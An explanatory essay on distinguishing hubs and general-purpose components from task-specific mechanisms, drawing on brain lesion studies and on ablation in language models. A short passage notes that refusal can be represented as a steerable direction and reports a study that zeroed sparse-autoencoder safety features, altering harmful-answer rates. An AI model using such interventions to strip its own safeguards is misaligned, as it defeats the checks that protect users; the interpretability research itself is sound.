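# Telling general-purpose hubs from task-specific mechanisms in brains and language models

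## What hubs, modules, lesions and ablations are

A printer stops working if its print head breaks or if the power goes out, but we can learn about printing only from the broken print head, because a power cut would also stop the lamp and the kettle. Neuroscientists face the same ambiguity when a patient loses an ability after a brain injury. Researchers who study large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, face it when they switch off part of a model and a behaviour disappears. The damaged or disabled part may have served only that task, or almost every task may depend on it, in which case we learn very little about the task that was tested.

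A lesion is damage to a part of a brain. Most human lesions come from strokes, tumours and head injuries, so researchers don't choose their location or shape. In an ablation, a researcher deliberately removes the activity of one part of a language model, or replaces it with something uninformative, and runs the model again. A part is a general-purpose component if removing it harms most tasks, and a task-specific mechanism if removing it harms one task, or a family of related tasks, and leaves others largely intact.

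Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the lesion method on a machine whose workings engineers know completely. They took a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, removed its transistors one at a time, and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,560 stopped all three games when removed, 1,565 made no difference, and the other 385 stopped one or two games. Even a transistor that stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, was not specific to that game, because transistors carry out small operations such as addition. Removing it might well have stopped a fourth game that nobody ran, so a lesion study can call a part "task-specific" only relative to the tasks it tested.

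Correctly identifying a component as specific to a task does not explain how the component works. In the parable in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those with faulty displays share damage to the video card. She learns that the card is necessary for video, but not how it produces a picture.

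### Networks and connectivity matrices

Researchers use terms from graph theory, the mathematics of networks, to say what it means for many tasks to pass through one part. A network consists of nodes and the connections, or edges, between them. Colombo and Weinberger (2017) explain in *Discovering Brain Mechanisms Using Network Analysis and Causal Modeling* that a node in a brain network can stand for a single cell, but in brain imaging it usually stands for a small region of tissue. An edge can have a strength, a direction, or both.

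The degree of a node is the number of its connections, or their summed strength. A hub is a node with unusually many connections, or with connections that spread unusually widely over the network. Several formulas exist for identifying hubs, and they capture different things. A module is a group of nodes whose connections to one another are stronger than their connections to the rest of the network. In a company, departments are like modules because colleagues talk mostly among themselves, and the few people who deal with everybody are like hubs.

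A connectivity matrix is a table of all the connections between nodes, with one row and one column for each node. Suppose a scanner records the activity of five brain regions for ten minutes, and an analyst fills a five-by-five table with the correlation between every pair. A value of 1 means that the activity of two regions rises and falls in perfect step, and 0 means that it has no linear relation.

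| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| **B** | 0.8 | – | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| **C** | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **D** | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | – | 0.8 |
| **E** | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | – |

Region A's row shows a strong correlation with B, a moderate one with C, and almost none with D or E. The matrix is symmetric across its diagonal because A's correlation with C is the same as C's with A. A matrix of directed connections may not be symmetric, because A can send signals to C without receiving any back.

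A region's degree is the sum of its row, which is 2.0 for C and 1.4 for each of the others. C is therefore the hub, although neither of the two strongest links involves it. A and B form one module, D and E form another, and C is connected to both. Analysts often discard weak correlations before counting connections, so whether C appears as a hub can depend on the cut-off they choose. With a cut-off of 0.3, C has four connections and every other region has two. With a cut-off of 0.6, only the links A–B and D–E remain, and C has no connections.

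### Wiring and correlated activity

The entries of a matrix can describe different kinds of connection. Structural connectivity refers to the nerve fibres that physically link one region to another, which anatomists trace by dissection or estimate from scans. Functional connectivity is the correlation between the activity of two parts over time. Two regions with no direct link can correlate strongly because a third region drives both. Colombo and Weinberger use a separate term, effective connectivity, for the causal influence of one part on another, which cannot be read directly from a wiring diagram or a table of correlations.

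A complete wiring diagram isn't always enough to predict behaviour. Biologists have long had one for the roundworm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons and more than 7,000 connections, but Colombo and Weinberger quote the neuroscientist Carandini's remark that science is hardly in a position to use it to predict what the worm will do.

### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process the tokens through a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, that passes from layer to layer. This running vector is the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe it as the central "highway" of the model. Each layer adds to the vector without replacing it. If x is the stream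 as it enters a layer, then, leaving aside some rescaling steps, the stream that leaves the layer is

x + Attention(x) + MLP(x + Attention(x)).

Each component in a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so the final vector is the initial vector plus every component's contribution. This makes ablation convenient, because a researcher can subtract one contribution and see what changes. However, later components then compute on the altered stream, so removing one component can also change their outputs.

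A layer's attention block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. A head moves information between positions in the text. One pair of its weight matrices determines which other tokens the head draws on, and another pair determines what it copies from them into the current token's vector. In the sentence "Mary put the book down because she was tired", a head might carry information about "Mary" to the position of "she".

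The MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"; many papers say "feed-forward network") handles each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, passes these through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. Each entry of the longer list is the activation of one neuron. Zhang and colleagues describe a neuron as a pair of weight vectors. The first determines which patterns in the stream activate the neuron, and the neuron adds the second to the stream in proportion to its activation. The simplest way to ablate a neuron is to set its activation to zero, so that it adds nothing to the stream.

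*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reviews evidence that one neuron commonly responds to several apparently unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore work with directions in activation space instead of single neurons. A vector of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction in that space is a particular mixture of the numbers. For some concepts, such as refusal of harmful requests, how far the vector extends along a certain direction indicates how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of that direction shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. Barez and colleagues caution that the model may also represent refusal in other ways, and that some concepts do not fit a single direction.

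Superposition is the proposal that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. These features seldom interfere with one another because most are absent from any given text. In large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to several features do not prove it, because *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that rotating two features' non-overlapping directions also makes each neuron respond to both features.

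If the hypothesis holds, removing one feature without affecting others is hard even in principle. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features that share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. Deleting everything along the first direction also reduces the second feature, read along its own direction, to three quarters of its strength.

### Carrying brain measures over to models

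Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, applied the network methods of neuroscience to transformers, with attention heads in place of brain regions. They measured structural connectivity from the weights alone, by computing how strongly an earlier head's output aligns with what a later head takes in. To measure functional connectivity, they ran each model on varied text, recorded the size of every head's contribution at each token, and correlated these sizes between heads. They borrowed the methods without claiming that transformers work like brains. They also left out the MLP blocks, which is a large omission.

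Two of their models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, each have 144 heads in 12 layers. Across the whole model, the match between wiring and correlated activity was close to zero (−0.03 in GPT-2 Small and 0.00 in Pythia). It was higher within parts of the models, reaching 0.40 in the early layers of Pythia and 0.20 in the middle and late layers of GPT-2 Small. A head that looks central in its wiring may therefore look ordinary in its correlated activity, or the reverse.

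The residual stream also distorts the correlations. All the heads in a layer receive the same stream, so their activity tends to rise and fall together even when no head influences another. Li and colleagues subtracted the effect of the stream's overall size before correlating the heads, much as brain imaging researchers sometimes remove a signal common to the whole brain. This reduces the distortion but doesn't show which heads affect which.

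### Two meanings of "general-purpose"

People may call a part general-purpose because it has many connections, which makes it a hub, or because most tasks fail without it, which makes it a general-purpose component. A printer's power cord is not a hub, since it has only one connection at each end, but the printer can't do anything without it.

In the table of correlations between five regions, C is the hub. If a surgeon removed C, the patient might still be able to do a task that needs only A and B, because the correlation of 0.8 between them could reflect a direct link that survives the operation. The patient would probably fail a task that needs A and D to exchange information, unless the brain found another route. Whether C is a general-purpose component depends on what the tasks require and on what can take over from C, and the table doesn't show either.

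There are good reasons to expect the two properties to go together in brains. Simulated removal of hubs quickly breaks a brain network into fragments, according to the review *Uncovering the Transcriptional Correlates of Hub Connectivity in Neural Networks*, and experiments that inactivate regions in living animals also link a region's centrality to its effect on the surrounding network. *Hub overload and failure as a final common pathway* reports that strokes involving hubs tend to have a worse outlook for movement and other functions, but argues that cognition should suffer more than basic movement and sensation. This harm is broad but uneven, and a worse recovery does not show that most abilities depended on the hub.

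Much of the evidence also measures something between a region's number of connections and the effect of its loss on behavior. *Brain hubs in lesion models* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2017) studied 96 patients with brain damage and looked for regions whose injury predicted a change in the layout of the whole functional network. It called these regions "lesion hubs". The label describes how damage affects the network, not what the patients could or could not do. The effects on patients' abilities can't safely be guessed from the network changes, since the simulations in *Modeling the Impact of Lesions in the Human Brain* (Alstott, Breakspear and colleagues, 2009) start from the observation that the consequences of a lesion depend "sensitively, often unpredictably" on its site.

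Counting connections is even less informative in a transformer. Every head and MLP block reads from the residual stream and adds its output back to it, so each has a possible path to everything in later layers. Only the strength of these paths, or their use on actual text, could distinguish a hub from other components. The weights determine a path's capacity, but not whether the model uses it on a given input.

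### Why the difference matters for safety

Suppose ablating one part of a model stops the model from explaining how to build a weapon. If that part is a general-purpose component, the model may have lost the ability to explain anything. A test that counts only dangerous answers would still score the ablation as a complete success. The mistake is easy to catch if the model starts producing gibberish, but much harder if the ablation damaged an ability that nobody thought to test.

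In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study three models across eight languages. These auxiliary networks re-express a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list. The researchers picked out directions whose activity predicted harmful or harmless answers, set that activity to zero while the model was writing, and measured the harmfulness, language and fluency of the answers. The interventions changed the rate of harmful answers, but they also made the model less able to stay in the intended language. In some cross-language interventions, the output switched language altogether.

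The damage was greater where the safety directions lay closer to the directions that mark a language. In Llama and Qwen, the two overlapped most in the late layers, where the safety signals were strongest, but in Gemma they stayed largely separate throughout. An intervention that does little damage in one model may therefore do more in another.

Permanent changes to a model's weights carry the same risk. Barez and colleagues report that early methods for rewriting single facts, such as ROME and MEMIT, substantially harmed general abilities, and that newer methods have largely reduced this harm. The improvement is some evidence that much of the early damage came from how researchers made the edits, and not from other abilities unavoidably depending on the part they edited.

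## How hubs in the brain are measured and what damaging them does

Two patients can have lesions of the same size, yet one loses a single ability and the other loses a dozen. Researchers use hub measures to try to predict this difference from the damaged region's place in the brain's network. Two such measures can rank the same regions in opposite orders, so any claim about "hub damage" depends on which measure was used.

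### The formulas

Degree, the number of a node's links, is the simplest measure. Betweenness counts the shortest paths between other nodes that run through a given node. In the network of five regions A to E, with a link wherever the correlation exceeds 0.3, C lies on the shortest path for four of the six pairs that don't include it (A–D, A–E, B–D and B–E), and no other region lies on a shortest path between two others. *Graph Theory Measures and Their Application to Neurosurgical Eloquence*, a 2023 review, also describes eigenvector centrality, which weights a link more heavily when it leads to a node that itself has many links.

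These measures take no account of modules. Roger Guimerà and Luís Amaral introduced two that do in 2005, for networks of chemical reactions in cells, and neuroscientists soon borrowed them. The within-module z-score compares a node with the other members of its own module:

z = (k_s − average k_s in the module) / standard deviation of k_s in the module,

where k_s is the number of the node's links inside its module. The participation coefficient measures how evenly a node spreads its links over all the modules:

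P = 1 − Σ (k_m / k)²,

where k is the node's degree, k_m is the number of its links to module m, and the sum runs over all modules. Consider three nodes that all belong to module 1 and have ten links each.

| Links to modules 1, 2 and 3 | Sum of squared shares | P |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 9, 1, 0 | 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.34 | 0.66 |

P is the chance that two links drawn at random from a node (putting the first back before drawing the second) lead to different modules. The three nodes have the same degree. If members of module 1 have an average of six links inside it, with a standard deviation of two, the three nodes' within-module z-scores are 2, 1.5 and −1, which ranks them in the reverse order from P.

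A provincial hub has many links, most of them inside one module, while a connector hub's links are spread over several. *Frequency-specific network topologies in the resting human brain* gives the usual cut-offs for the participation coefficient, P. A hub is provincial if P is at most 0.30, a connector if P is above 0.30 and up to 0.75, and "kinless", meaning it has no clear home module, if P is above 0.75.

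P cannot exceed 1 − 1/M in a network of M modules, although many papers say it approaches 1 when a node's links are evenly spread. The ceiling is 0.67 for three modules and 0.75 for four, so a network with four modules cannot contain a kinless hub. P also ignores how many links a node has. A node with just three links, one to each of three modules, scores 0.67, which is higher than the busy node in the last row of the table. *A New Measure of Centrality for Brain Networks* points out that the z-score assumes the numbers of links follow a bell curve, whereas in brain networks most nodes have few links and a small number have very many.

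Hubs may also form a rich club, a set of high-degree nodes with more links among themselves than expected from their degrees alone. Bertolero and colleagues proposed an alternative, the "diverse club", made up of nodes with high participation instead of high degree.

### Why members of a large module look like hubs

In 2013 Jonathan Power and colleagues objected to using degree to identify hubs in networks built from correlations. If region A's activity closely follows B's, and B's closely follows C's, then A's will usually resemble C's as well. Nodes in the same module therefore tend to be linked to one another, and a node's degree comes to depend on the size of its module. A node in a large module can have a high degree without being more important to the network.

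Suppose a module has 60 nodes, each linked to all the others and to nothing outside the module. Each has a degree of 59 and a participation coefficient of 0. Now suppose a node in a module of 15 is linked to its 14 fellow members and to five nodes in each of three other modules. It is the only one of these 61 nodes that links different modules, and its participation coefficient is 0.68. But its degree is only 29, so ranking by degree places it below all 60 members of the large module.

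Power and colleagues proposed replacing degree with two measures, the participation coefficient and system density. System density counts how many different brain systems have territory near a given point. They reasoned that places where many systems meet are well positioned to pass information between them. The two measures identified different hubs from those found using degree. Studies based on degree had often found hubs in the default mode network, a large set of regions that are more active at rest than during most tasks. Power and colleagues argued that these regions have high degree mainly because their network is large.

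The objection is weaker for maps of physical wiring, where a link requires actual fibres. Crossley, Mechelli and colleagues (2014), in *The hubs of the human connectome are generally implicated in the anatomy*, used scans of 56 healthy people to map the wiring between 401 regions. The size of a region's module explained only 7% of the variation in degree. Degree and participation were still far from interchangeable, sharing about 34% of their variance.

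Studies disagree on where the brain's functional hubs are. According to *Meta-connectomic analysis maps consistent, reproducible, and transcriptionally relevant functional connectome hubs*, some place them at the sides of the parietal lobe and others along the midline, and only some include the visual and movement areas. The choice of measure also matters for lesion network mapping, whose maps can resemble a map of degree, or how connected each region is.

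### What a lesion does to the network

If connector hubs keep the modules working properly, damage to them should disturb the whole network more than damage to provincial hubs. Gratton, Nomura and colleagues (2012), in *Focal Brain Lesions to Critical Locations Cause Widespread Disruption*, tested this in 35 patients with lesions from strokes, head injuries or tumours. They use "hub" only for nodes with a high within-module score and call nodes with high participation "connectors". They scanned 24 healthy people at rest, built an average network with four modules, and computed P and z for each region. They then gave each patient two damage scores, the average P and the average z of the regions the lesion hit, both weighted by how much of each region it had destroyed.

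The outcome was the modularity of the patient's own network, a number that is high when links fall inside modules more often than chance would produce:

Q = Σ (e_i − a_i²),

where e_i is the share of all links that lie inside module i, and a_i is the share of all link ends that belong to its nodes.

Patients with more damage to connectors had lower modularity (r = −0.41), but damage to nodes with high within-module scores showed no such relation (r = 0.14). Lesion size didn't predict modularity either. Of two patients with lesions of about the same size, the one with little connector damage had a modularity of 0.48, and the one with a lot had 0.21. Connector damage accounts for only about 17% of the variation in modularity between patients.

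The effect also appeared in the undamaged hemisphere, where the correlation was −0.44 at the threshold that Gratton and colleagues highlighted. The correlation was weaker at other thresholds, down to −0.09 when they kept only the strongest 5% of links. The patients as a group also had lower modularity than the healthy volunteers, but this comparison is hard to interpret because the patients averaged 60 years old and the volunteers 24. Comparing patients with one another avoids most of that problem, but not all of it, because the patients ranged from 17 to 84 and the reported checks, which covered lesion size, connection strength and thresholds, didn't include age.

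The direction of the effect is surprising, because removing a connector from a network should in theory raise modularity, since most of the links removed with it run between modules. In the five-region example, the best division puts C in a module with A and B, and Q is 0.11. Deleting C leaves only the links A–B and D–E, which both lie inside modules, and Q rises to 0.5. *Investigating the network consequences of focal brain lesions*, which compares real lesions with simulated ones, describes the same prediction from models that treat a lesion as the deletion of nodes. Gratton and colleagues found the expected relation in healthy volunteers, where people with fewer connectors had higher modularity, but they found the opposite relation in patients.

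They concluded that losing a connector makes the surviving network reorganise in a way that harms its modules. If so, a simulation that only deletes nodes can predict an effect in the wrong direction. The direction may also depend on the site of the damage. Yuan and colleagues found two types of "lesion hub", and damage to each type was associated with network changes in a different direction. An ablated language model is simpler in this respect because its remaining weights stay fixed when a researcher removes a part.

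### What a lesion does to the patient

Gratton and colleagues measured networks rather than abilities, but they predicted that damage to provincial hubs would cause specific deficits and damage to connectors a wider range of them. Two years later David Warren, a neuroscientist at the University of Iowa, and colleagues including Power tested a similar prediction. According to the University of Iowa's *Research may help inform prognosis and rehabilitation efforts* (2014), they studied 30 patients from the Iowa Neurological Patient Registry, a long-running collection of people with stable, well-documented lesions. Nineteen had damage to one of six locations with high participation and system density, and the other eleven had damage to one of two locations with high degree.

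Patients with damage at high-participation sites were, on average, significantly impaired in all nine areas assessed, which ranged from perception, memory and language to emotional functions and everyday behaviour. The high-degree group was significantly impaired in three: executive functions (planning and the control of one's own thinking), emotional functions and adaptive behaviour. These counts overstate the contrast somewhat, because the high-degree group had eleven patients and the high-participation group had nineteen, and a smaller group needs a larger deficit to reach statistical significance. In a direct comparison between the groups, which is better evidence, the high-participation group did significantly worse in seven areas, all except perception and emotional functions.

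The lesions in the two groups were of similar size, as Medical News Today reported, so lesion size alone doesn't explain the result. But the result rests on a handful of locations, which differ in much besides their hub scores. Warren, Denburg and colleagues later tested whether network theory adds anything to what clinicians already know, in *Brain network theory can predict whether neuropsychological outcomes will differ*. They asked neuropsychologists to predict patients' cognitive profiles from the location of their lesions, then compared the predictions with the patients' actual results. Network theory helped predict where the outcomes would differ from the clinicians' expectations.

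A large cortical lesion can destroy several specialised areas at once and so look like damage to a hub. Lesions in a small, deep structure give a sharper test. Hwang, Shine and colleagues (2021), in *Neuropsychological evidence of multi-domain network hubs in the human thalamus*, studied 20 patients from the Iowa registry whose lesions lay entirely within the thalamus, a structure near the centre of the brain that exchanges signals with most of the cortex. They compared these patients with 21 others who had lesions elsewhere. The lesions averaged about 1.3 cubic centimetres in both groups.

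The thalamic patients did worse than the others on tests of executive function, naming, and memory after a delay. The largest gap was on a test in which people connect numbers and letters in alternating order as fast as possible. On average, the thalamic patients scored 2.15 standard deviations below the general population norm, and the others scored 0.30 above it. The groups did not differ significantly on simpler tasks, such as connecting numbers alone or copying a complicated figure.

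Twelve of the 20 patients had impairments in several domains, and their lesions overlapped at one site in the front, middle and upper part of the left thalamus. The other eight patients' lesions spared this site. Using scans of healthy people, Hwang and colleagues found that the damaged tissue had higher participation coefficients in patients with deficits in several domains than in patients with deficits in one domain or none. Lesion size did not explain the breadth of the deficits, though a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 20.

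Hwang and colleagues found a real but small difference in participation, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.16. This distance is 0 when two sets of values have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap. The two kinds of site differed much more in the activity of a gene typical of "matrix" cells, which are thalamic cells whose fibres spread diffusely over the cortex, across the borders between areas. The gene was more active at the sites linked to several deficits, with a distance of 0.48. This suggests that diffuse wiring makes these sites so important, and that participation computed from correlated activity captures that wiring only roughly.

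Breadth of impairment is also hard to separate from severity. A patient who does badly on everything will fall below the cut-off on more tests, even if only one underlying process has suffered. To check this, Hwang and colleagues used 145 patients with lesions outside the thalamus and a similar average level of impairment to work out how many tests a patient at each level of severity usually fails. Eleven of the 12 thalamic patients failed more tests than that. Yet Hwang and colleagues concede that they cannot fully separate breadth from severity, and suggest that the lesions may disturb some process that all the tests require, such as keeping the current task in mind. In that case the thalamic site would still act as a general-purpose component for these tests, but its importance would come from one widely needed job rather than from the number of systems it connects, which is the hub account's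 explanation.

The site's connections fit the pattern of the deficits. They were spread over four networks involved in control, memory and emotion, and were close to zero for the networks that handle vision and movement. So even a connector hub may connect only some of the brain's systems. In *Three Distinct Sets of Connector Hubs Integrate Human Brain Function*, Gordon, Lynch and colleagues (2018) divided connector hubs into three sets: those that join control networks to processing networks, those that join control networks to the default mode network, and those that join control networks to each other. Deleting each set in simulations affected the networks differently. We can't predict from a hub's high participation coefficient which abilities would be impaired by damaging it.

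### Hubs or the fibres between them

The largest of these lesion studies gave the least support to the participation coefficient. Reber, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive impairment after focal brain lesions*, compared two predictors of general cognitive impairment in groups of 402 and 102 patients. One was the participation coefficient of the damaged grey matter, which contains the cell bodies. The other was the edge density of the damaged white matter, the fibres that connect regions. Edge density is the number of connections that pass through a point. Damage to white matter with high edge density was associated with cognitive impairment in both groups. Damage to grey matter with high participation had a weaker and less consistent association, and six other measures of grey-matter hubs were no better as predictors.

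This result is hard to reconcile with those from Warren and from Hwang. Rivalry between laboratories can't be the explanation, because four of the scientists behind the thalamus study also worked on Reber's. Part of the conflict disappears because the researchers were testing different things. Warren picked locations with extreme scores, which makes a difference between groups easier to see. Hwang and colleagues tested whether damaged sites differed in participation on average. Reber and colleagues tested how well participation predicts impairment across a large, mixed collection of lesions. A measure can differ reliably between groups and still predict individual cases poorly.

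But some of the harm that Warren attributed to the loss of a hub may have come from cut fibres instead. A stroke that destroys a patch of cortex often cuts the white matter beneath it, and lesions matched for size can still differ in the connections they sever. In edge-dense white matter, connections between many pairs of regions run through the same small space, so a lesion there can impair performance on many tasks without damaging any node of the network.

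Griffis, Metcalf and colleagues (2020), in *Damage to the shortest structural paths between brain regions*, studied 114 stroke patients in St. Louis. They laid each patient's lesions over an atlas of fibres from healthy people to estimate which connections had been cut. On average, nearly 20% of all pairs of regions had lost their direct connection or had a longer shortest route between them, and the extensive losses came mainly from damage deep in the white matter. The group had already found that disruptions of functional connectivity after stroke follow these disconnections more closely than lesion size, lesion location or damage to supposed grey-matter hubs. This earlier finding supports Reber's result only indirectly, because it concerns correlated activity rather than cognition. In patients with gliomas, a type of brain tumour, *The relationship between radiotherapy dose and cognitive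 outcomes* found that 64% of the structural connections between hubs differed from those of healthy people, compared with 11% of the functional connections.

The hub effect on cognition has been independently replicated less than the number of papers suggests, because Warren and Hwang drew on the same registry. Hwang and colleagues repeated their analysis on the 145 patients with lesions outside the thalamus. Damage linked to deficits in several domains again lay in tissue with higher participation, mostly at the side of the frontal lobe and the back of the parietal lobe, but the difference was again small (a distance of 0.11). Two other papers provide some support. Arbula and colleagues (2020) found broad impairment after surgery for tumours in the left frontal lobe, and *Hub overload and failure as a final common pathway* reviews evidence that dementia after a stroke is more likely when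 the lesion involves major functional hubs.

A later study from the thalamus group, *Thalamocortical contributions to cognitive task activity*, used brain scans of healthy people doing 127 tasks. It found that the parts of the thalamus active in many tasks overlapped with its network hubs. A statistical model that predicted activity in the cortex from activity in the thalamus became less accurate when the researchers deleted these parts. This agrees with the lesion result, but a region can be active during a task without being necessary for it, and the researchers deleted parts of a model, not of a brain.

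On current evidence, damage to connectors tends to impair cognition more than damage to regions that merely have a high degree in a correlation network. It is still unclear how much of that harm comes from damage to the region itself and how much from damage to the fibres that pass through or near it.

### Why hubs look abnormal in so many disorders

If hubs matter to so many abilities, many different diseases might affect them. Crossley and colleagues pooled 392 published studies of 26 neurological and psychiatric disorders, including schizophrenia, depression, Parkinson's disease, dyslexia and sleep apnoea, with 9,874 patients in all. Each study compared patients' scans with those of healthy people and reported where the patients had less grey matter. Crossley and colleagues then placed the affected points on their wiring network of 401 regions and checked whether those points fell on hubs.

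Points affected by disease generally had more connections than other points, with a median degree of 60 compared with 47. Disease had affected 22.5% of the tissue in rich-club regions but only 9.8% elsewhere. The result held when Crossley and colleagues defined hubs by participation or betweenness, and when they replaced the wiring map with a network of regions that tend to be active in the same tasks.

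The pattern is less uniform for individual disorders. Affected points had a higher median degree in 20 of the 26 disorders, but the difference was statistically reliable in only nine, including Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia and temporal lobe epilepsy. The affected hubs also differed between disorders. Schizophrenia mostly affected regions in the middle of the frontal lobe, while Alzheimer's disease affected the inner temporal lobe and parietal regions. Only the thalamus and the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories, were consistently abnormal in both.

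One explanation is that hubs are vulnerable. They have higher blood flow, use more glucose and maintain longer connections than other regions, so a disease that deprives cells of energy or breaks long fibres should harm them most. Disease may also reach them more easily. *Prefrontal connectomics*, a 2021 review, describes models in which a harmful agent spreads from cell to cell along the brain's connections, so it has more routes into a highly connected region. Damage elsewhere can affect hubs too. In *Macro-connectomics and microstructure predict dynamic plasticity patterns in the non-human primate brain*, a lesion study in monkeys, the regions that were the strongest hubs beforehand lost the most participation soon after the injury. However, that was a change in correlated activity, whereas Crossley's data concern lost tissue.

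Perhaps hubs are no more fragile than other regions, and damage to them is easier to notice. A disease might be equally likely to strike any region, but people might see a doctor only when it damages one that many abilities depend on. Crossley and colleagues accept that this could explain their result. To test it, they propose exposing an animal's whole brain to the same harm, such as a lack of oxygen, and checking whether the hubs suffer more damage than the rest.

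The literature may also be unbalanced. Schizophrenia alone supplied 51 of the 392 studies, so the regions it affects would have dominated a simple pool of all the studies. Crossley and colleagues therefore drew seven studies from each disorder for their combined map. The hub effect also survived when they left out the neurodegenerative diseases, for which other researchers had already reported it. But weighting the disorders equally cannot correct for which disorders were chosen. All 26 were conditions that had been diagnosed and considered worth scanning, and the analysis included only studies that had found a significant loss of grey matter. Damage that causes no symptoms is never included, so this bias would push the result in the same direction as the greater visibility of hub damage.

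Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerve cells that control movement, was the only disorder in which the affected regions had a reliably lower degree than the rest. Crossley and colleagues note that many of its patients have only motor symptoms, and suggest that the link with hubs may hold mainly for disorders that impair cognition or cause seizures. This is roughly what we would expect if researchers choose which damage to study based on symptoms, but the exception is based on eight studies with 132 patients in total.

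## How a specific deficit is told from a general one

Researchers can't tell from a region's connections which abilities depend on it, so they have to test those abilities directly. They can put the results in a table with one row for each lesion and one column for each task. Suppose patients with lesions at site X, Y or Z score lower than healthy people by the following numbers of points.

| Lesion | Task A | Task B | Task C |
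|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 40 | 38 | 41 |
| **Y** | 35 | 2 | 1 |
| **Z** | 3 | 30 | 2 |

A lesion to X lowers scores on all three tasks by about 40 points, so X is a general-purpose component, at least for these three tasks, while Y is specific to A. A researcher who tested only task A would see no difference between X and Y, and might even mistake X for the place where the brain carries out task A.

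Each row shows which tasks one lesion harms, and each column shows which lesions harm one task. Column A shows that task A needs X as well as Y, which row Y alone does not show. A researcher who studied only patients with lesion Y would therefore have a correct but incomplete account of task A.

The two readings also differ on how specific Y is. Along the row, Y lowers the score on A by 35 points and the scores on the other tasks by an average of 1.5, a gap of 33.5. Down the column, Y's 35-point drop exceeds the average drop from the other two lesions by only 13.5, because X raises that average. Without X, the gap would be 32. Researchers who ablate parts of language models fill in the same kind of table, but unlike neuropsychologists, they can choose which lesions to include as rows.

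### Single and double dissociations

When a lesion impairs task A but spares task B, neuropsychologists call the result a single dissociation. The lesion may have damaged something only A needs, or it may have damaged something both tasks need, with A suffering because it is harder. Suppose both tasks draw on one shared resource, such as attention, and A needs 90% of the normal supply while B needs only 50%. A lesion that cuts the supply to 70% will then impair A and spare B.

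Monkeys with damage to the temporal lobe had trouble telling objects apart by sight but not by touch. In 1955, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber pointed out that sight might just be more vulnerable than touch. He asked for a double dissociation, meaning that another lesion should disrupt touch to a similar degree and spare sight.

Lesions Y and Z form a double dissociation between tasks A and B, which no single resource can produce, however much the tasks differ in difficulty. The patient with lesion Z does better on A than the patient with lesion Y. If scores on both tasks rise with the same resource, Z's patient must have more of it left and should do at least as well on B, but in fact scores 28 points lower. Henson (2011), in a reply to the psychologist Saul Sternberg, qualifies this kind of argument in two ways. It requires that scores never fall as whatever they measure rises, and because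 all measurements contain noise, the data can be evidence against a single-module account but can't strictly refute it.

Patients have to be compared with each other on the same task, a point the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice developed in his 1988 book, *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*. Otherwise, a difference in severity can look like a double dissociation. If one patient scores 60 on task A and 80 on task B, and another scores 50 on A and 40 on B, each does better on a different task, but the first scores higher on both. The second may just have lost more of a single resource that both tasks use, if losing it lowers scores on B more than on A.

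### Plaut's network

Many neuropsychologists went further and concluded from double dissociations that the brain has a separate part for each of the two tasks. Sternberg (2003), in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, describes modules as "parts that are independent in some sense, and functionally distinct". Sternberg's test is separate modifiability, meaning that one part can change while the other stays the same. These functional modules differ from the densely linked groups of nodes in a brain network.

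In 1995 David Plaut showed that a double dissociation can appear without a separate part for each task. He used an artificial neural network that read words aloud through their meanings. One set of connections led from the letters to the features of the meaning, and a second set, the "clean-up" connections, adjusted a rough meaning towards the nearest familiar one. Every word used both sets. Damage to the connections from the letters impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, while severe damage to the clean-up connections did the reverse. Concrete words had more features in their meanings, so during training the network came to rely more on the clean-up connections to read them.

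Plaut also compared many random lesions of the same size at the same place. Their effects varied, which is a problem because researchers have often based their conclusions on two patients with striking deficits.

John Bullinaria and Nick Chater replied in 1995 that in a network with few units, losing one can by chance impair some items much more than others. In larger networks that spread each item over many units, they found only single dissociations, not double ones. This is a good answer to dissociations that come from one lucky lesion, but a weaker one to Plaut's main result, which held on average over many lesions. Max Coltheart and Martin Davies replied in 2003 that double dissociations were never meant as proofs. They support a theory of separate parts if that theory explains the data better than its rivals, even if another explanation is possible.

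The double dissociation in Plaut's network reflected a real difference, because the two sets of connections did different work. But it would have been wrong to label one set "concrete words" and the other "abstract words". A double dissociation shows that at least two things in a system can fail separately, but finding out what they do requires testing more tasks.

### The multiple-demand network

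The multiple-demand network is a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes of both hemispheres that become active during many kinds of demanding task. If any part of the cortex is general-purpose, this network should be. Researchers have linked it to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems when earlier learning is little help. But regions that respond selectively to language lie beside it in the frontal lobe, and their exact positions differ from person to person. When a patient loses fluid intelligence after frontal damage, the damage may have been to either set of regions. Damage to the language regions could explain the loss if, as some theorists hold, language is the foundation of complex thought.

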